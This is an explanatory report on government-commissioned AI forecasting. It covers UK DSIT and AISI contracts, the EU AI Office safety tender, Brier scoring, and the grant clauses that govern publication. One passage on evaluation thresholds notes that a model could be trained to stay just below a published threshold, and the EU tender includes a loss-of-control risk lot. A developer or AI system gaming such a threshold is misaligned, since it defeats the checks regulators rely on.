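# Government-commissioned AI forecasts and the limits on publishing them

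## What governments buy when they commission AI forecasts

In January 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the research organisation Rethink Priorities under a contract that eventually came to £66,201. The notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2024), describes the work in one line as "Assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks." The public can learn from that line that DSIT paid for forecasts, but not which events they covered, how likely the forecasters thought those events were, or whether they happened.

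In government-commissioned AI forecasting, governments pay people outside government to judge how AI will develop and what may follow from it. They want these forecasts because a law or a defence programme takes years to have effect, while AI systems change within months. The sponsor is the government body that pays for the work, and the supplier is the outside group that does it. The deliverable is whatever the supplier must hand over, such as a report, a dataset, a briefing or a set of probabilities. Sponsors publish some deliverables and withhold others. If a search finds no deliverable, the sponsor may have withheld it, but the project may instead have ended early, or its findings may have gone into a document with another title.

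### Forecasts, trend analyses, scenarios and evaluations

A forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity, ideally with a probability and a date. For example, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This was his own view and not commissioned work, but it has the event, number and deadline that a sponsor would want. A supplier can also combine several people's estimates into one, which is called an aggregate forecast.

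A trend analysis measures past change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced AI models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can finish on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI found that this length has been doubling every few months and that the doubling has become faster. The measurement becomes a forecast only when someone extends it to a stated date. If models can now finish tasks of *h* hours and the length doubles every *d* months, then the projected length *t* months from now is *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). The projection depends heavily on *d*. Over one year, a doubling time of six months multiplies the length by 4, and a doubling time of three months multiplies it by 16. Recent models exceeded AISI's earlier trends, so forecasts that extended those trends would have been too low.

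A scenario describes a possible future, often without a probability. For example, the Government Office for Science, which gives scientific advice to UK ministers, developed a first set of AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023, published it in 2025 and then revised it because capabilities, investment and adoption had all grown so much. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the first set, deliberately leaves out new government intervention so that officials can test a policy idea against each future. All the futures are therefore difficult, and the report cautions that their risks are not inevitable. This design helps planners, but the scenarios can't be scored in the ordinary way, because if ministers act on them, the world without new intervention never arrives and nobody can find out whether the description of it was accurate.

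An evaluation is a test of what an existing model can do. On 1 December 2026, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, says that the model solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. AISI tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI says that the version it put on sale has stricter safeguards. AISI's staff had expected to use the test for several months, an informal forecast that turned out to be wrong. If AISI had published that forecast beforehand with a probability and a date, outsiders could have scored it.

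DSIT bought both forecasting and evaluation work in 2024. A second Contracts Finder (2024) notice shows that Rethink Priorities began a contract to create sets of test tasks for AI systems on 8 January, the same day as its forecasting contract. The two products need different checks. Readers can score a forecast against later events. They can do the same with a trend analysis extended to a date, or with a scenario that has a probability and a way of telling whether it came about. An evaluation makes no claim about the future, so readers instead check whether the test was sound and repeatable. Evaluation results can also be used to score forecasts. For example, an AISI evaluation can settle a forecast of whether any model will pass a given AISI test by the end of June.

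### The sponsoring bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within DSIT, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

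In the United States, the nearest counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, in line with an executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess rival states' AI systems. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, puts its funding at $10 million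 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The US intelligence community, the group of agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates, writes assessments of foreign threats for the President and Congress, many of them classified. The State Department deals with AI through diplomacy and arms control, and the Defense Department deals with it as a buyer and user of military systems. The security agencies have recently gained influence over AI policy. President Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead his new Super Intelligence Force, and also appointed the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, to it.

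### Contracts, grants and in-house work

A contract commits the supplier to deliver something specific to the sponsor. One example is *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), an order placed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with the research institute RAND Europe. Dated 5 December 2025, it is for "the provision of the Deliverables" in a project to monitor AI adoption and risks in critical national infrastructure. Buyers often publish an award notice naming the supplier, but not every notice helps readers find the work itself. Find Tender's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) carries the title of a report that anyone can look up and read, while the one-line notice for DSIT's forecasting contract names no document.

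With a grant, the sponsor supports a purpose rather than buying a product. The recipient usually proposes the research, keeps more control over it than a contractor would, and publishes it in the ordinary academic way. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Grants suit open questions of that sort. A department that needs the probability of a particular event before making a decision has more reason to use a contract, which lets it set the question and the delivery date.

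When a government's own staff do the forecasting, there is no supplier. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a repost of an AISI job advertisement, offers candidates the chance to lead work on AI capability trends and forecasts, using tools that include expert interviews, surveys and forecasting methods. This kind of work produces no award notice, so someone who searched only the procurement records could wrongly conclude that a government had no forecasts on a subject.

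The categories also overlap, because a finding that appears under a government body's name may rest in part on a supplier's work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own research on more than 30 advanced AI systems, but AISI also buys help with such research. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records one such contract, from July 2025.

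### Conditions for scoring a forecast

A scoreable forecast meets four conditions:

- It is public.
- It is dated, so that a reader knows when the forecaster made it and by when the event must happen.
- It states a probability or a quantity.
- It has resolution criteria, meaning a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the event happened.

Official warnings often meet some of these criteria but not others. In November 2026 AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes this warning, which AISI called highly uncertain. The warning is public, but it has no deadline or probability, and the word "could" makes it consistent with any outcome.

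The same news report mentions a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence, that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure in the next two years. This warning has a deadline but still no probability. It also shows why forecasts need resolution criteria. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry, which forced services offline that same month. One reader may hold that an AI-assisted attack is an AI-powered one and that benefit payments are critical infrastructure, and another may deny both. Unless the forecaster has settled such points in advance, readers can disagree about whether the predicted attack has happened.

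The usual measure for forecasts that meet the conditions is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who claims no knowledge.

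Whatever probability a forecaster believes, she gets her lowest, and so best, expected Brier score by stating it. Suppose she believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance. If she states 0.8, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and states 1.0, she scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, for an expected score of 0.2. A supplier who knows that the sponsor will use the Brier score therefore has no reason to sound more certain, or more cautious, than he is.

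A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, however. If Hubinger's figure was exactly 0.1 and the ten years pass without catastrophe, his Brier score would be 0.01, and a colleague who had forecast 0.01 would score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and they hardly help to decide who judged the danger better. If the catastrophe did happen, nobody would be left to calculate the scores. A sponsor that wants to know how good its forecasters are therefore needs many forecasts, most of them about nearer and more ordinary events, such as test results, company spending or a model's release date. For a quantity such as spending, the forecaster can give the probability that it will pass a stated threshold, and the Brier score still applies.

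### Reasons to publish and to withhold

Publishing a forecast lets outsiders check it against events and lets other forecasters learn which methods worked. If a department checks its forecasts privately, it is judging its own work, and others cannot learn from the results. Public accountability is another reason to publish, since taxpayers fund the work and ministers may rely on it. On 7 September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director to press for a meeting that it had requested in July and that was still unconfirmed almost two months later. MPs who cannot get a meeting can still question a published document. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency, public understanding and trust as reasons for releasing the institute's first trends report, but it applies them to evidence about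 what AI systems can do now. A forecast is probably harder for a government to release, because it may turn out wrong in public.

Security is the strongest reason for not publishing. A thorough study of AI risks to power and water supplies could show an attacker their weak points, and a detailed cyber evaluation could show which methods work. But governments can also invoke security too broadly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, though the centre has since helped to write ten voluntary practices for dealing with incidents in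 AI training and testing. It is not publicly known whether the centre is withholding finished reports.

Protecting companies' secrets is another reason to limit publication. Sponsors often depend on AI developers for unreleased models and private test results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Companies can refuse, and AJ Bell relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Whatever the cause in that case, a body that depends on voluntary access has good reason to be careful with what developers tell it.

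Security and commercial secrecy need not cover a whole deliverable. In many cases, a sponsor could publish a forecast's probability, date and resolution rule while withholding the analysis behind them, which may reveal far more. Those three items take up only two or three lines and will often reveal little.

The argument from candour is harder to divide in this way, because it concerns the judgement itself. Advisers who expect publication may soften what they write, or leave out a number that would embarrass a minister. There is little evidence on whether they do. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter dated 29 November, and his office published it the next day. In it, the institute told him bluntly that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Perhaps the prospect of publication did not soften the advice.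 The institute may also have written the letter to be published and given the Prime Minister its more exact estimates in private.

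## How commissions are placed and what the spending record shows

How a government obtains a forecast affects how much outsiders can learn about the commission. Some sponsors publish a full list of tasks before choosing a supplier, while others publish a single line weeks after the work has started.

### Purchase routes

In a direct award, the sponsor chooses a supplier without a competition. British rules allow this only in certain cases, and DSIT has argued that no other supplier could do the job. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)*, a notice for the test-writing contract that began alongside the forecasting one, justifies the choice of Rethink Priorities "owing to technical reasons". The same sentence, with the supplier's name changed, appears in DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), the award notice for a contract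 with the security company Trail of Bits. DSIT does not explain in either notice which skill other suppliers lacked.

The Procurement Act 2023 introduced a transparency notice, in which a department explains a direct award before making it. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), published on 23 April, explains that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the next International AI Safety Report. DSIT published the £720,000 award to Mila, the Canadian research institute that had helped deliver the earlier editions, nearly four weeks later. Other organisations therefore had some time to read the reasons and object.

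In a call-off, the department orders from a list of suppliers that have already qualified. DSIT uses RM6200, a government list for AI services. Contracts Finder has one category for all call-offs, so the category alone does not show whether the department invited several suppliers to bid or bought from one without competition.

This route does put some of the contract online. In late 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ordered "private capture the flag evaluations" from Rethink Priorities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a person or an AI system has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The published order form gives estimated first-year charges of £817,500 and a term from 3 December 2024 to 3 June 2025. It requires weekly update meetings, at least early in the project, and defines two missed deliverables or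 milestones in a month as a critical failure. DSIT blacked out names and signatures under the personal-data exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. For the deliverables, the form refers the reader to Order Schedule 20, a separate document, so the public cannot see what the supplier had to produce.

A government research project can also end early for administrative reasons. DSIT added a clause to the order form that let either side stop the work on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice. It did so because contracting had taken longer than expected and the department hadn't yet confirmed its budget for the next financial year. If DSIT had used the clause, some deliverables might never have existed, and an outsider looking for them later could easily have suspected DSIT of withholding them.

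An open tender lets any qualified organisation bid. Because the sponsor has to describe the work well enough for strangers to price it, an open tender shows more about what the sponsor wants than the other routes do. The European Commission used an open tender for the AI safety contracts described below. Suppliers also compete in a restricted procedure, but the buyer first selects which ones to invite to bid.

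Grants don't have award notices on the procurement sites, because the government isn't buying a service. Outsiders depend on the funder or the recipient to announce them, as AISI did with its 60 alignment projects. A list of contracts therefore omits forecasting funded by government grants, as well as forecasting that officials do themselves.

### The 2024 forecasting contract

The Contracts Finder notice for Rethink Priorities' forecasting work gives the contract's value as £66,201 at the top of the page but still shows £44,134 in the award field. DSIT edited the notice on 19 March 2024 to record the higher total and a longer contract, ending on 28 March. Anyone who uses the award field will therefore understate the contract's cost by a third.

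The contract's value rose by exactly half, from £44,134 to £66,201. Contracts Finder shows the same proportional rise, from £155,011.76 to £232,517.64, for the evaluation contract that began on the same day. A direct award for cyber evaluation and advice to AISI also rose by half, from £195,434 in the award field to £293,151 after amendment (Contracts Finder, 2024). All three contracts lasted about twelve weeks. DSIT most likely bought eight weeks of work from each supplier and then four more at the same rate, though the amended notices no longer show the original end dates. The title of the Trail of Bits contract, which includes the words "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", also fits this pattern.

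If that is right, DSIT was paying for researchers' time at least as much as for a finished report. The forecasting work would have cost about £5,500 a week, enough for a small team. People who work alongside officials for three months may deliver their forecasts in meetings, memos and spreadsheets, and never write a titled document that the public could search for.

The notice's one-line description doesn't help settle this, and the notice lists the legal basis only as "Other: Direct Award". DSIT published the notice on 15 February 2024, more than five weeks after the work began, so outsiders couldn't have used it to comment on the questions before the forecasters started.

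Three web searches found no report from this contract. They found other official work on the future of AI, including *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science produced itself. The searches did not cover Rethink Priorities' website or GOV.UK separately, so a report could be on either.

No result could be found, which is a fairly weak finding. It doesn't show that DSIT suppressed anything, since the department may never have asked for a public report. The project probably didn't end early, because DSIT recorded the extra time and money only nine days before the contract's final end date, and departments don't usually extend work they have given up on.

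The evaluation contract is slightly better documented because DSIT also entered it on Find a Tender, the government's other procurement site, but the two entries differ. On Find a Tender, DSIT lists the contract as concluded on 15 February 2024 for a total of £155,011.76, whereas the Contracts Finder entry has the work starting on 8 January and costing 50% more. Someone may have typed the publication date into the wrong field, or the work may have begun before the paperwork was complete. The latter seems to have happened with the capture-the-flag order, which both sides signed nine days after its official start.

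### AISI's later commissions

Rethink Priorities has since won a far larger contract. In July 2025 its British arm became AISI's research and evaluation partner for cyber and autonomous capabilities. Find a Tender lists the contract at £5 million, double DSIT's first estimate of £2.5 million, and the notice gives no reason for the increase. The listed total may be a ceiling on what AISI can spend, so the eventual cost could be lower.

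Eighteen organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized businesses, competed for this contract. DSIT gave 70 per cent of the marks for quality, 20 for price and 10 for social value. The official form still lists the contract under awards made "without prior publication of a call for competition", because DSIT invited bids through the RM6200 list and did not advertise to the whole market. Trail of Bits' uncontested contract is under the same heading, so a researcher can't use that heading to count direct awards accurately.

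Under the £5 million contract, DSIT wanted research and evaluations to inform decision-makers about AI security risks, their impacts and how to reduce them. Research into impacts may well involve some forecasting, but the notice doesn't require a dated probability, so this is not clearly a forecasting contract. The four Rethink Priorities contracts described here have a combined listed value of about £6.1 million, and the only one whose description mentions forecasting accounts for about 1 per cent of that. DSIT may have bought other forecasts under vaguer descriptions, but judging by these notices, it has spent much more on finding out what AI systems can do today than on forecasting.

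In October 2025 AISI also commissioned SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI governance and risk modelling, to review how AISI assesses risk, for £63,542.92. This was another direct award, and the entry is hard to find because its title is "Justification". DSIT's *Justification* (2025) gives the reason for skipping a competition as an absence of competition for technical reasons, and repeats those words in the box for an explanation.

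SaferAI's review is connected to forecasting because an institute assessing a risk usually has to judge how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. The review could therefore have covered how AISI arrives at its probabilities and whether it later checks them. But the notice describes the task only as a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies". This is a contract about methods and not clearly one for forecasts, since SaferAI could have completed the task as described without making any predictions.

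Trail of Bits' contract could mislead a reader in the opposite direction. DSIT's description says the £406,100 was for developing structured evaluations of cyber capabilities, but the title calls the work an "impact assessment" of the worldwide spread of AI cyber capabilities, so someone searching for forecasts by title would probably count it as one. The sponsor was the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's forerunner.

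A long-term contract can hide the individual questions commissioned under it. DSIT (2025) awarded the consultancy Frontier Economics £3 million, after a restricted procedure, to supply AISI with research and analysis from January 2025 to January 2027. AISI sets each project in a later "statement of work", as its needs emerge. This suits a field where nobody can list the right questions two years ahead. The notice neither mentions forecasting nor rules it out, so AISI could order a forecast under the contract and the public record would still show only the original £3 million notice.

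The contract with RAND Europe on critical infrastructure has a more definite subject, the risks that arise as operators build advanced AI into essential services. DSIT (2026) wanted methods for identifying and monitoring these risks, and regulators and government departments were to use the results to prepare. The work cost £348,959 and ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026. The results could be used in a trend analysis, but DSIT's description doesn't include a requirement to extend that analysis into a forecast.

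### What Epoch AI discloses

Suppliers sometimes reveal commissions that a search of government sites would miss. The research nonprofit Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress, lists consultations for DSIT in 2024/25 and "technical consultations" for the EU AI Office in 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* doesn't give the sums, questions or deliverables for these consultations, though it gives the month and usually the amount of each donation.

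The list may also be incomplete, because Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. A contract the size of Rethink Priorities' forecasting job, which was worth more than $50,000 even before the extension, would exceed that limit, but a few days of paid advice to officials might not. An experienced forecaster could give a department probabilities on a dozen questions in that time, so the cheapest commissions may include some of the most direct forecasts.

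Epoch AI states in *Making sense of AI* that it publishes its research by default. When choosing clients, it considers whether the work will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It makes exceptions when publication isn't possible, "for example, when consulting for governments on sensitive topics". It says these cases are rare and that it looks for acceptable compromises, but it does not identify the clients involved. The statement is good evidence that some government work of this kind stays private, but not that the DSIT or AI Office consultations did, or that either included a forecast.

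A supplier can give readers useful information in a few words. In the same list, Epoch gives the year 2025 and the product, a "Data Insight on GPU generations", for its work for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds ambitious research. GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run most AI models, and Data Insights are short analyses that Epoch publishes. Readers can therefore tell what the work is about, what form it takes and where to look for it. They can't tell any of this from Epoch's entry for DSIT, which gives only the word "consultations".

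### The EU's AI safety tender

The European Commission told the public much more about what it wanted to buy. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help in enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9.08 million, divided into six lots, which are parts of a tender that suppliers can bid for separately. Five lots each cover one kind of risk:

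- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation of people
- sociotechnical risks, meaning wider harms to society.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission has cited this lot as an example of how it is following the recent, rapid development of agents.

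The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice, whose text appears on a Lithuanian procurement site, covers contracts that support the law of the same name. For each of the five risks, the supplier holds workshops with the AI Office to build a risk model, scenarios and matching thresholds. It then develops new evaluations, fits existing public ones into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure for using them. The AI Office can also order special studies, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI model's help than without it. The amount of each kind of work varies by lot.

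The suppliers must also give the Commission regular briefings on new models, sources of risk, methods of drawing out a model's abilities, safeguards and incidents. Of all the tasks, these briefings are the closest to a standing forecasting service, but the topics listed in the notice are recent developments and do not include predictions about future ones. A supplier may still offer predictions, since officials who hear about a new capability will naturally ask what comes next. Outsiders will be unable to score any predictions that a supplier makes only in these briefings.

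If the Commission published the thresholds, forecasters could use them as resolution criteria, for example by stating the probability that some model will reach a given score on a biology test by a certain date. But a company could also train a model to stay just below a published threshold. Outsiders will have difficulty using the evaluation tools, because the notice requires the new ones to be private to the Commission. That requirement is reasonable, because once test questions circulate on the internet, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the results no longer reliably measure what a model can do.

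The suppliers themselves have made two of the winners public. The research nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and its three subcontractors include GovAI for threat modelling. The work will last three years, and FAR.AI says the group will brief the Commission regularly. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, won the sociotechnical lot with several partners. They held their first project meeting in January, and the work will continue until the end of 2028.

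Five searches found no official award notice and no lead contractor for the lots on cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation and agent testing. The manipulation lot has a known subcontractor, FAR.AI, which says it will do red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). As with Rethink Priorities' missing report, the failed searches don't show that the Commission concealed the awards. Still, the public has a detailed account of what the Commission set out to buy but a less complete one of who is supplying it.

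### American awards and shared suppliers

The US evidence is thinner. SecureBio (2026) describes its European work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after an award from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as CAISSI was then called. That award also paid for evaluations, whereas the State Department's contract with the consultancy Gladstone AI led to a public report about future risks. These examples don't show whether the US government has bought few forecasts or many. Finding out would take a search of the federal spending database, USAspending.gov, which nobody has done for this comparison.

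Several of these suppliers work for more than one government. SecureBio has contracts with both the United States and the EU, while SaferAI and Epoch AI have each worked for both Britain and the EU. This is partly an advantage, because few organisations have the necessary skills and a supplier can apply what it learns from one sponsor to its work for another. But if Britain and the EU consult the same dozen researchers and reach the same estimate of a risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had consulted different people.

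### Commissions compared

Few of the commissions in the table are for forecasting. The others are included because a forecast could form part of them, or because a reader might mistake them for forecasting contracts. "Not checked" means that nobody looked for the output when making this comparison, so the sponsor may or may not have published it.

| Sponsor | Supplier | Sum | Question | Deliverable | Output found? |
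|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Rethink Priorities | £66,201 (originally £44,134) | AI developments, outcomes and risks | Not stated | None found in three web searches |
| DSIT | Rethink Priorities | £232,517.64 (originally £155,011.76) | What AI systems can do | Sets of test tasks | Not checked |
| DSIT | Rethink Priorities | £817,500 (estimated first-year charges) | AI systems' cyber skills | Private capture-the-flag evaluations; details in a separate schedule | Not checked |
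| AISI | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | Cyber and autonomous capabilities | Research and evaluations | Not checked |
| AISI | SaferAI | £63,542.92 | AISI's methods of assessing risk | Review | Not checked |
| AISI | Frontier Economics | £3 million | Set in later statements of work | Research and analysis | Not checked |
| AISI | RAND Europe | £348,959 | AI risks to critical infrastructure | Methods for identifying and monitoring risks | Not checked |
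| AI Foundation Model Taskforce | Trail of Bits | £406,100 | AI cyber capabilities | Evaluations | Not checked |
| AISI | Mila | £720,000 | State of AI safety | International AI Safety Report, 2025/26 | Published |
| DSIT | Epoch AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Consultations | Not checked |
| EU AI Office | Epoch AI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Technical consultations | Not checked |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Epoch AI | Not disclosed | Generations of AI chips | Data Insight | Not checked |
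| European Commission | FAR.AI and partners | Part of €9.08 million | CBRN risks | Risk models, evaluations and briefings | Not checked; work continues |
| European Commission | Technopolis Group and partners | Part of €9.08 million | Sociotechnical risks | Risk models, evaluations and regular reports | Not checked; work continues |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | SecureBio | Not disclosed | Biological threats | Evaluations | Not checked |

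## Contract terms that decide who may publish

A supplier may want to publish a finished forecast that the sponsor would rather keep private. Whether it can depends largely on the terms it accepted before the work began, so a supplier such as Epoch AI, which normally publishes its research, has to settle the question before it signs.

Five kinds of clause matter, and they affect a supplier in roughly this order:

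- An ownership clause decides who holds the rights in the results.
- A confidentiality clause limits what the supplier may disclose.
- A prior-review clause makes the supplier show a text to the sponsor, or get its consent, before releasing it.
- A publicity clause governs announcements, names and logos.
- A termination clause lets the sponsor stop the work and the payments, which can discourage a supplier from publishing something it has every right to publish.

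DSIT's one-line notice for its forecasting contract with Rethink Priorities includes none of these terms. DSIT's 2025 standard agreement for the Alignment Project, AISI's funding programme for alignment research, is a fuller British example. It is a research grant agreement, so it shows the department's standard terms for researchers it funds, not the terms of a forecasting contract. It applies only to grants that DSIT pays for, because the project's other funders may use their own agreements.

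### Ownership and confidentiality in DSIT's grants

Under paragraph 17 of the agreement, the recipient owns the "IPR Material" (IPR stands for intellectual property rights). This covers everything the recipient and its staff produce during the funding period, including reports, databases, information and know-how. A written probability with a date would fit that definition.

In return, DSIT receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the material, including by publishing it, to support other projects. DSIT can therefore publish a recipient's forecast without asking, even if the recipient has come to regret it, at least when publication would support another project. The licence is non-exclusive, so the recipient keeps its own right to publish, and neither side can use ownership to stop the other from publishing.

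The agreement's definition of confidential information looks much more restrictive. It includes "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities", which, read alone, could seem to make every finding secret.

The definition of confidential information covers the forecast, but paragraph 12.1 only prohibits the recipient from disclosing confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning DSIT, without DSIT's written consent. Paragraph 17 gives the recipient the rights in its own material, so its findings normally don't belong to DSIT, and paragraph 12.1 doesn't stop the recipient from publishing them.

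This reading is less secure in two situations, the first of which is joint work. AISI assigns each project a research sponsor, a staff member who helps shape the proposal and then follows the project. If the sponsor and the recipient arrive at a probability together, the agreement doesn't clearly establish who owns it, because "IPR Material" covers only what the recipient's side produces.

The other is a forecast that draws on DSIT's private information, such as unpublished test results. The agreement defines confidential information to include anything the parties derive from such material. DSIT could argue that a probability partly derived from its test results is confidential too, while the recipient could reply that the judgement was its own. The agreement doesn't resolve this, so a careful recipient would ask for consent.

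A recipient that works only from public evidence is in a much stronger position to publish, because the definition of confidential information excludes anything that is already public, that the recipient already had, or that it developed without access to confidential material. Paragraph 12.4 also lets both sides keep using techniques and ideas they learned during the project, provided they don't reveal the other side's secrets. A forecasting group could therefore reuse its method on new questions even if it could not publish one of its answers.

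Paragraph 12 does not place a duty of secrecy on DSIT to match the recipient's. The department can share the recipient's confidential information with other departments and with its contractors if it takes suitable precautions, and can disclose it where the law requires, including under freedom-of-information law.

### Review, publicity and termination in DSIT's grants

The agreement does not require the recipient to get approval before publishing results. It defines "Publication" as any announcement, comment or publicity material from the recipient about the funded work or about DSIT, but no operative paragraph uses the term. The drafters may have taken the definition from a longer template that had an approval clause.

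The spending rules favour publication. If DSIT's grant manager regards the award as a research grant, the recipient can use the money to publish and publicise its results, such as a forecast. It can also use the money to give evidence to a parliamentary committee, but not to lobby, for example by campaigning for a new law based on the forecast.

At a webinar in August 2025, applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether the funders would have to approve research outputs in advance. According to DSIT's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), this "will likely be determined on a case-by-case basis", and applicants should clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. When another applicant asked about restrictions on publication, DSIT again said it would depend on the case, and told applicants to check with their research sponsors if they expected to publish.

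The written answers and the agreement can both be accurate. The Alignment Project has several funders, and it offers venture capital to some companies as well as grants to researchers. DSIT said that standard grant reporting rules would generally apply, and gave commercial or sensitive information in the venture-backed projects as a reason for extra restrictions. "Case by case" may therefore mean that publication limits apply to some company investments but not to university grants.

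The answers probably don't bind a recipient by themselves, because they aren't among the documents that make up the agreement, which are the grant letter and six annexes. However, DSIT could add a publication condition to an individual grant letter, which takes precedence over the standard terms if the two conflict. A recipient would have little chance of removing that condition, since DSIT told applicants that the funding agreement is typically not negotiable. DSIT can also attach conditions when a recipient asks to change the agreement, for example to get more time.

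Even without such a condition, the advice to check first creates an informal prior review. A researcher who has monthly calls with her sponsor is unlikely to publish a surprising probability without mentioning it first. The sponsor may thank her or suggest different wording, and a reader of the final paper can't tell which happened.

The publicity terms in paragraph 22 mostly require the recipient to give credit. The recipient must acknowledge DSIT's support in materials and presentations about the project, and its publicity must name the programme and carry the department's logo. The paragraph doesn't require a disclaimer, so readers could mistake a researcher's forecast of 30 per cent for the government's own estimate unless the researcher adds one. DSIT can order a recipient to stop using the "Funded by UK Government" logo, but that power doesn't cover the findings.

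DSIT can also publicise the project, using information from the application and from the recipient's regular performance reports. If a recipient puts provisional probabilities in a monthly report, DSIT may release them before the recipient considers them ready. A cautious forecaster would keep early numbers out of those reports or clearly label them as provisional.

DSIT's greatest leverage is financial. Either side can end the agreement for any reason with at least 30 working days' notice. DSIT can act faster if it finds an "event of default". One such event is when a director or employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period. DSIT may then suspend payments, end the grant, or demand back some or all of the money it has already paid. If it thinks the recipient can fix the problem, it must first allow a reasonable opportunity to do so.

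The agreement doesn't define disrepute. On an ordinary reading, a well-argued forecast about AI capabilities wouldn't count as causing it, even if the forecast were alarming. A recipient might worry more about publishing a forecast that AISI's own tests would probably miss a dangerous model. DSIT normally pays monthly in arrears, and the agreement's dispute procedure doesn't cover disputes about DSIT's right to withhold funds or terminate. A small research group that has already paid its staff may therefore prefer to ask permission to publish even when it doesn't need to.

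A template can't show whether or how often DSIT uses these powers. The signed agreements may also differ from the published template, which still contains an internal note, beside the list of default events, about whether the text needs changing, and several cross-references to a "paragraph 0" that doesn't exist. The wording on disrepute is therefore weaker evidence of what recipients signed than the wording on ownership, which DSIT confirmed in its answers to applicants.

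### British service contracts

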